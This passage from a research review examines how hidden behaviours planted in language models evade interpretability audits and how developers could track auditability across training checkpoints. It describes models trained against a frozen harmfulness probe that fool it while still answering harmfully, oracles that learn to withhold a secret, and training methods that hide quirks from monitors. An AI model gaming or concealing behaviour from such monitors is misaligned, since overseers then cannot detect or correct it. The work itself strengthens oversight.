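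- **Logit lens.** This converts an activation directly into next-word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer.
- **Jacobian lens.** This does the same, but first applies a linear approximation of the layers that the activation has yet to pass through.

In the main tests, all four techniques worked on differences between the quirky model's activations and those of a reference model without the quirk. Like Minder and colleagues, the researchers used prompts unrelated to the quirk, because a real auditor wouldn't know which subject to ask about.

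### Which quirks were hard to find

The training method had a large effect on how easily a hidden behaviour could be found, even at similar QER. Among the OLMo submarine models, the logit lens at the last layer gave submarine-related words an average total probability of 0.69 after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, but 0.03 after integrated preference training. No training method produced the easiest or hardest models to audit for every quirk and base model.

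Integrated preference training came closest to making hidden behaviours consistently the hardest to find. For every quirk in both base models, its scores with the activation oracle and with steering were essentially the lowest or second-lowest. However, the logit lens score for the food quirk in OLMo was higher after integrated training than after any other method.

Integrated training hid the submarine quirk in OLMo even though the integrated model saw about 7,000 submarine pairs, compared with 368 for the model fine-tuned on submarine pairs alone, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the result. The other 378,000 pairs may explain it, because a model also trained on them gains little from leaning towards submarines all the time and has to learn when the subject is relevant. A shift that appears only in military discussions doesn't show up on unrelated prompts.

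The researchers also trained 96 student models on the answers of quirky teacher models. They generated the answers from prompts about the quirk's subject, sometimes adding an equal number of prompts about other subjects, and matched each student's QER to its teacher's. The table shows how often an examiner identified the quirk from the activation oracle's descriptions.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
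|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated preference training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

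Distillation lowered average accuracy for every quirk in both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The other three techniques showed similar trends. With preference-trained teachers of either kind, the examiner identified the student's quirk only 5.6% of the time. That is close to what noise can produce, since the researchers estimated that false matches could account for up to 6.4% at one tested layer, though almost none at another.

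These percentages are averages over 240 investigations of each model. One grader checked each investigation for the right topic, and another checked it for details. The percentages are for whichever layer gave the better result, which a real auditor would not know in advance. If a model scores near zero, repeating the same procedure probably won't reveal its hidden behaviour, however many times the auditor tries.

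Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models using the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, although their mixing also weakened the behaviour. About 36% of the conversations that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates, which may have reduced the effect. Much stronger dilution might also work better. The integrated submarine model in OLMo saw about 54 other pairs for each submarine pair, while the mixed versions saw one.

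The quirk was also generally harder to find, at similar QER, when the researchers generated new submarine examples instead of adapting an existing dataset. Changing the order of the data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are probably not accidents of a single training run. But the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk in OLMo, where the tools performed poorly anyway and the scores had little room to vary.

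SAEs performed too poorly to be included in the main comparison. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models activated quirk-related features clearly above noise. On prompts about military subjects, the SAE detected the submarine habit in all five models tested. An SAE may therefore help an auditor who already suspects what subject a quirk involves, but it was a poor way to discover that subject. AuditBench gives some support for this, since adding an SAE helped the agent little overall.

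### Why distillation might hide a quirk

A distilled model's quirks are harder to find than its teacher's, even though its circuits can be easier to isolate. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to find in fine-tuned models partly because the training data has an unnatural style. The model learns the style along with the quirk, and the tools detect both. A student learns only from the teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in the teacher's ordinary way of writing, so it doesn't acquire the same stylistic trace.

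This would help explain why the kind of teacher matters. A teacher trained on demonstrations imitates whole answers, many of which another language model wrote or rewrote, so it may pass some of their style to its student. In preference training, both answers in a pair may share that style and differ mainly in the quirk. The training then rewards the quirk much more than the style, so the teacher has less of the style to pass on.

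A control experiment gives some evidence against the explanation. It used teachers that were instructed to show the quirk rather than trained to. These teachers had not learned from unnatural data, so their students' quirks should have been hard to find, but the oracle identified them unusually well. The comparison isn't clean, because the instructed teachers also showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated prompts, and an examiner could identify some of their students from ordinary outputs. The instructions for Gemma also allowed submarine references that felt out of place. Natural answers from the teacher may therefore matter more than distillation.

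Dilution may also contribute. The researchers kept the teacher's answers whether or not the quirk appeared in them. A teacher with the food quirk showed it in only about one answer in nine, so its student learned mostly from answers without it. But distillation also hid the submarine quirk, which appeared in about three quarters of the teachers' answers, so dilution can't be the main reason in every case.

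Every student had a different base model from its teacher, with OLMo teaching Gemma and Gemma teaching OLMo. A student with the same base model as its teacher might reproduce more of the teacher's internal shift and be easier to interpret. Developers distil both between models with the same base and between models with different ones. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, so the results are relevant to that case, but R1's answers covered many more subjects than those of a teacher asked mainly about food or war.

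### What the scores leave open

Models with a billion parameters may be too small for behaviours such as strategic deception, and a liking for Italian food is a crude substitute for such behaviour. We can't tell from the experiments whether a larger model would represent a harmful aim more clearly or spread it over more of its computation.

Two models with matching QERs can also behave differently. One might mention submarines in passing and the other might discuss them at length. Both would count as showing the quirk, but it might be easier to detect in the second. In a summary of the first version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect that such differences remain after matching.

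The scores depend heavily on having a reference model. For the OLMo submarine model with the clearest trace, the logit lens gave related words a total probability of 0.69 when applied to the difference between the two models' activations, but only about 0.00001 when applied to the quirky model alone. This is expected, because activations on a prompt about poetry mostly concern poetry, and the small shift towards submarines shows up only after subtraction. For the food quirk, the oracle's scores without a reference model were about the same for every training method. An auditor without a reference model might not notice that one method hides a quirk better than another, because the tools do badly in either case.

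A developer can usually provide an earlier checkpoint as a reference model, but an outside auditor may not have one. The reference doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues could still identify planted facts when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, although the difference then also included the effects of all the chat training. A behaviour that was already in the reference model doesn't show up in the difference.

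The tool can also cause a low score. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a secret word and then used oracles to find it. In one set of tests, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time. Refitting a probe helps, but an oracle trained on the secret-keeping model named the word only 35% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secrets scored 71%. A probe could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had learned not to report information it still contained. An auditor who updates an oracle to match a new checkpoint could therefore make it miss the very behaviour that the checkpoint hides.

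### Behaviours that nobody planted

An unplanned behaviour in a production model would probably leave less of a trace than most planted ones. Production training covers many subjects and tasks, so it is less likely to make a model lean constantly towards one of them. *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) adds that narrow training doesn't directly constrain most of a model's behaviour, which can change in strange ways. Those changes may give an auditor clues that wouldn't exist in a production model.

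The integrated models come closest to testing this, and they were among the hardest to audit. Even for these models, the researchers wrote or selected examples that consistently showed one quirk. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely.

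In other ways, an ordinary model may be easier to audit than the AuditBench results suggest. Every AuditBench model was trained not to confess its behaviour, whereas nobody trains an ordinary model to deny that it flatters people. Even so, behaviours that appear in everyday answers were easy to find. Using only conversation, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, and it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. A developer can also search the training data for examples of a suspected behaviour. The examiner, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that is now more than a year old, so a current one might do considerably better with the same tools.

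How often a hidden behaviour appears may matter as much as whether anyone planned it. People using the model are likely to notice a frequent behaviour, whatever its origin. A behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find, because the auditor needs either the right prompt or a trace in the activations, and diverse training makes such a trace less likely.

This affects how much reassurance an audit can give when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds such a behaviour with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there is

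$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

If $p$ is 20% and $s$ is 41.1%, the average for directly trained models, the probability falls to 13%. If $s$ is 5.6%, the figure for students of preference-trained teachers, it falls only to 19%. Nobody has measured $s$ for unplanned behaviours in production models, because that would require knowing which behaviours the audits had missed.

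## How to track auditability from one checkpoint to the next

A developer can measure whether a change in training has made a model harder to audit, even without knowing how many hidden behaviours audits miss. They do this by repeating the same measurements on successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers have made most of these measurements separately, and a developer could combine them into one routine.

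### Fixing the questions and the test data

Before training starts, the developer writes down what an examiner should be able to find out, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a text contains personal data. For each question, they choose labelled test prompts, a layer, a token position, a chat format and an alarm threshold, and keep them the same for every checkpoint. Picking the best layer separately for each checkpoint would inflate the scores.

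The test prompts have to stay out of the training data. The developer should also set aside a second batch of prompts and use it only to confirm surprising results.

### What to measure

At every checkpoint, the developer scores the frozen probe on the test prompts, then trains a refit probe on separate labelled prompts and scores it on the same test. The developer also needs a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that uses the words but not the activations. If the probe is applied to prompts, the baseline's score is the same at every checkpoint, so the developer calculates it once. If the probe is applied to the model's replies, the words change with the model, so the developer must retrain the baseline each time.

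The developer uses one frozen SAE to measure each feature's correlation between two checkpoints. The correlation stays at 1 even if a feature responds to the same text at half its old strength, so the developer should also record each feature's average strength. Otherwise, a feature could drop below an alarm threshold without anyone noticing.

To track circuits, the developer picks a few tasks that every checkpoint can do and, for each task, searches each checkpoint for the smallest set of components that reaches a fixed accuracy. If the set grows from 30 components to 45, an examiner has more to explain. If it stays at 30 but its members differ more between checkpoints than between repeated searches on one checkpoint, the model may be using different components for the task.

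The developer tracks written reasoning with a monitorability suite. Guan and colleagues' suite gives a monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The difference between the monitor's scores with everything and with only the actions and final answer shows how much the reasoning adds. As models improve, misbehaviour may become too rare to test. Guan and colleagues hope that the suite's neutral tests, such as mathematics, would still give some indication of how well a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

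Some comparisons between models leave out any evaluation in which one of the models showed too little of the target behaviour. Averages from different comparisons can therefore cover different evaluations, so a developer following a long training run should report each evaluation separately. They should also keep the transcripts so that they can rescore them if they replace the monitor.

Planting behaviours takes too many resources to repeat at every checkpoint. Developers can instead do it when they change the training recipe substantially, for instance by adding a distillation stage. They can plant the same few behaviours under the old and new recipes, make sure each behaviour appears equally often in both models, and compare how often an examiner finds them.

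| Result at the new checkpoint | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Frozen and refit probes both hold | The probe still works, though its threshold may need adjusting |
| Frozen probe falls, refit probe holds | Drift: the information moved but is still readable |
| Frozen probe holds, refit probe rises | The model also separates the classes in a way the old probe ignores |
| Both fall, but a nonlinear probe or another layer works | The information is entangled at this layer or easier to read elsewhere |
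| Both fall everywhere, but behaviour still depends on the property | The tools miss information that the model uses |
| Both fall everywhere, and behaviour no longer depends on the property | The model may have lost the information |
| Probe does no better than the text-only baseline | The probe may rely on wording |
| SAE reconstructs well, but feature correlations fall | The old feature labels may be wrong |
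| Circuit grows at the same accuracy | The task depends on more components |
| Monitor gets worse with the reasoning but not with actions alone | The written reasoning has become less informative |
| Examiners find planted behaviours less often at equal strength | The new recipe makes behaviours harder to find |

### How small a change the scores can show

An AUC based on 300 positive and 300 negative examples compares 90,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of only 0.001. But each prompt appears in 300 pairs, so one unusual prompt affects them all. For $n$ examples per class and an AUC of $A$, a standard approximation gives

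$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n^2},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positive examples both score above the same negative one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one positive example scores above two random negatives. Here $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853, and the standard error is 0.013.

If the developer uses new prompts at each checkpoint, the two errors combine to $\sqrt{2}\times 0.013$, or 0.018. A measured difference must exceed about 0.036 to be significant at the 5% level. This test would detect a true fall of 0.05 about 70% of the time, but a fall of 0.02 less than 20% of the time. To detect a fall of 0.02 80% of the time, the developer would need roughly 2,000 examples per class.

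Using the same prompts at both checkpoints is much cheaper. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference falls from 0.018 to 0.008, and 300 examples per class can detect a fall of 0.02 about as well as they could detect a fall of 0.05 with no correlation. The developer can estimate this error directly with a bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement, recalculating both AUCs on each draw, and measuring how much their difference varies.

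Small drops can also add up. Ten successive drops of 0.01 would each look like noise, but together they would lower a probe's score from 0.90 to 0.80. The developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with the first one as well as the previous one. But testing many probes produces false alarms. Four monitors at six layers make 24 tests, and about one of them will appear significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed.

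Estimating a monitor's alarm and detection rates at a given threshold takes more data than estimating its AUC. If 3 of 300 harmless prompts set off an alarm, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Harmless prompts are easy to collect by the thousand, but examples of misbehaviour are harder to find. If a model cheats 50 times and the monitor catches 40, the monitor's true detection rate could easily be ten points above or below 80%.

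### Isolating one training choice

A checkpoint from the end of a training stage reflects everything that happened in that stage. To isolate one choice, such as weight decay, the developer starts two runs from the same checkpoint, uses the same data in the same order, and changes only the weight decay. Comparing the runs after the same number of steps shows the practical effect of the choice, while comparing them at equal loss shows whether it affects auditability apart from making the model better or worse at its task.

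The developer also has to repeat each run with different random seeds. Duan found a spread of up to 0.024 AUC between three seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.014. If so, with three runs per setting, a difference of less than about 0.03 AUC between settings could be due to chance, however many prompts the developer used.

In Duan's experiments, QLoRA damaged the probes more than ordinary LoRA did, and Duan suggests that quantization becomes riskier when developers combine it with fine-tuning. But the adapters' training goals may also explain the difference, because Duan trained all the QLoRA adapters for safety, while the LoRA results also include adapters for general instructions and privacy. A cleaner test would use one set of training examples and compare four versions of the model: the original, one that is only quantized, one that is only fine-tuned, and one that is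 both.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may not have time to recheck them all after every update. Duan therefore tested whether information available before the update could predict how much AUC each probe would lose. The predictors used four kinds of information:

- the model, monitor, layer and type of update
- the probe's original accuracy and calibration
- measures of how little room it had before becoming unusable, and whether the update targeted the behaviour it monitors
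- the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the class averages compared with the spread within each class

Predictions from the first kind alone had a rank correlation of 0.669 with actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Adding the second and third kinds raised it only to 0.681, and adding geometry raised it to 0.703. Most of the useful information therefore comes from facts any operator already has.

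Duan also compared the trained predictors with simple tables of average losses, using cases unlike the training cases. The results table gives the rank correlation for the better trained predictor and the better average-loss table.

| New to the predictor | Table of averages | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
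| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The large gain for a new family of updates may be partly an artefact, because Duan counted LoRA and LoRA folded into the weights as separate families, although they affected the probes almost identically. When Duan left one out, the other remained in the training data, and a predictor given each adapter's purpose could match the two. The same problem affects the test on new updates.

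The third row is the relevant one for a developer with a new model. There, the trained predictor was only slightly better and fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. The test covered only two models, so it is weak evidence either way. The predictions are still useful for deciding which probes to recheck first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the trained predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a simpler method did. Duan recommends using it this way, but not as a substitute for measurement.

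### Repairing a probe without labels

When a frozen probe fails because of drift, the operator can often repair it without labelling anything. They run the same unlabelled prompts $x_i$ through the old and updated models and collect the activations $h(x_i)$ and $h'(x_i)$ at one layer. They then fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The simplest version minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert A\,h'(x_i)-h(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

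From then on, the operator applies $A$ to each new activation before the old probe scores it:

$$w\cdot(Ah')+b=(A^{\top}w)\cdot h'+b.$$

As the right side shows, this is the same as giving the probe new weights, $A^{\top}w$. With plain least squares, these are the weights that best reproduce the old probe's scores on the unlabelled prompts. The result is still a linear probe, so realignment can't recover anything that a linear probe with ideal training data would miss. The same map works for every probe on that layer.

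Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, fine-tuning update, layer and seed. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired all the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for XSTest. A repair counted if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or restored the AUC to above 0.70. That standard is generous, but the recovery was usually much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

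As a control, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each new activation with the right old one.

Realignment could mislead an auditor if the update changed what the model represents, not just where it represents it. Suppose a probe detects lies, and the updated model lies in answer to many questions that the old model answered honestly. If those questions are among the unlabelled prompts, the fit uses the old, honest activations as targets for the new, dishonest ones. The map then learns to remove the difference that the probe should detect. Duan's tests couldn't reveal this problem, because all four monitors' labels described the prompt, which was the same for both models.

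If none of the prompts used for the fit contain personal data, they provide little information about the direction that a privacy probe uses. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 numbers, so the matrix has almost 13 million entries, and a few hundred prompts can't determine it without extra constraints. The operator still needs labelled examples to check that the repair worked and to reset the threshold.

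### What developers and auditors do now

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its abilities and safety test results at release. To show that auditability had changed, the card would also have to include results from an earlier checkpoint, measured with the same probe, prompts and monitor. Guan and colleagues compared finished models from several companies and found that OpenAI's tended to have more monitorable reasoning, but the comparison doesn't identify the training choices behind the differences.

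OpenAI's investigation of its faulty graders came closer to the routine described here because it tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training. OpenAI's automated detection system could catch the same mistake in later runs, but it covers only one way reasoning can become less informative. Redwood Research considers it plausible that training on older models' outputs, or the side effects of rewarding the output, do more damage than the small amount of accidental grading.

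Redwood Research also suggests that developers could publish the average difference between the scores that graders give with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.5, access to the reasoning shifts scores by an average of 2% of a standard deviation. An outsider could combine that figure with the number of affected attempts to estimate the pressure on the reasoning. The total amount of training also matters, but OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood judged that OpenAI's account wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of presenting evidence selectively.

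Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States, where six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord a form of industry self-regulation.

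The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

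None of these reports mention probes, written reasoning or comparisons between checkpoints, but the accord allows for them. If a company uses a probe as one of its controls, an auditor who assesses whether the control works should test the probe again after each fine-tuning update. The January standards could require such tests, but an auditor could satisfy the accord's broad wording by reviewing documents without examining any checkpoint.

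### What tracking costs and who can do it

Tracking probes takes little compute. With 600 prompts of 100 tokens each, the model reads 60,000 tokens and doesn't have to generate any. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer benchmark questions correctly. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the method took about 3 minutes per checkpoint, compared with about an hour to generate and grade the answers. Networks trained on early checkpoints also worked on later ones.

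The savings came with some loss of accuracy. On one pretraining checkpoint, the best of these networks averaged an AUC of 0.79, and a linear probe reached only 0.58. Both measured ability rather than auditability, but a developer could track safety probes about as efficiently.

The other measurements take more compute. A monitorability suite needs long answers from the model and a second model to read them. Circuit searches run the model many times with different components removed, and tests with planted behaviours require new training runs. A sensible schedule would run the probes at every checkpoint, the feature, circuit and monitorability tests at the end of each training stage, and the search for planted behaviours only after a major change to the training recipe.

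Storage is a smaller problem. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The activations for 600 prompts at six layers, with 8,192 numbers each, take up about 59 megabytes. The developer could save only the activations, but could not then try a new question on the old model.

Keeping the full checkpoints also helps an outside auditor, who may not want the developer to know the test prompts in advance. The auditor can bring new prompts each time and run them through both the old and new checkpoints, which keeps the statistical advantage of using the same prompts on both. Without the old checkpoint, the auditor must either reuse prompts the developer has seen or accept much larger errors. Open projects such as OLMo 3 publish checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can test the routine on those even if companies don't give them access to frontier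 models.

### When the score becomes a target

A tracked score becomes less informative once developers train or select models to improve it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* took two models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a harmfulness probe's score, with a penalty that limited other changes. When the probe was frozen, the models learned to satisfy it completely, but their answers remained harmful, with ratings above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

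In the tracking routine, this would look like ordinary drift, because the frozen probe would fail and a refit probe would still work. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the probe's score influenced training.

Updating the probe throughout training worked much better. Harmful answers became less common, and in a separate experiment Qwen3-14B's honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. But a good score didn't guarantee good answers. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers to harmful requests became garbled.

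A developer can also distort the score without training on it. Suppose they try 20 recipes that are equally auditable, score each on a separate sample of 300 prompts per class, and keep the one with the highest AUC. With a standard error of 0.013, the winner's score will be about 0.024 too high on average. Retesting the winner on unused prompts removes this error, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that repeated selection may favour models that suit one probe. To detect that, an outside auditor needs probes and questions the developer has never used to choose between models.
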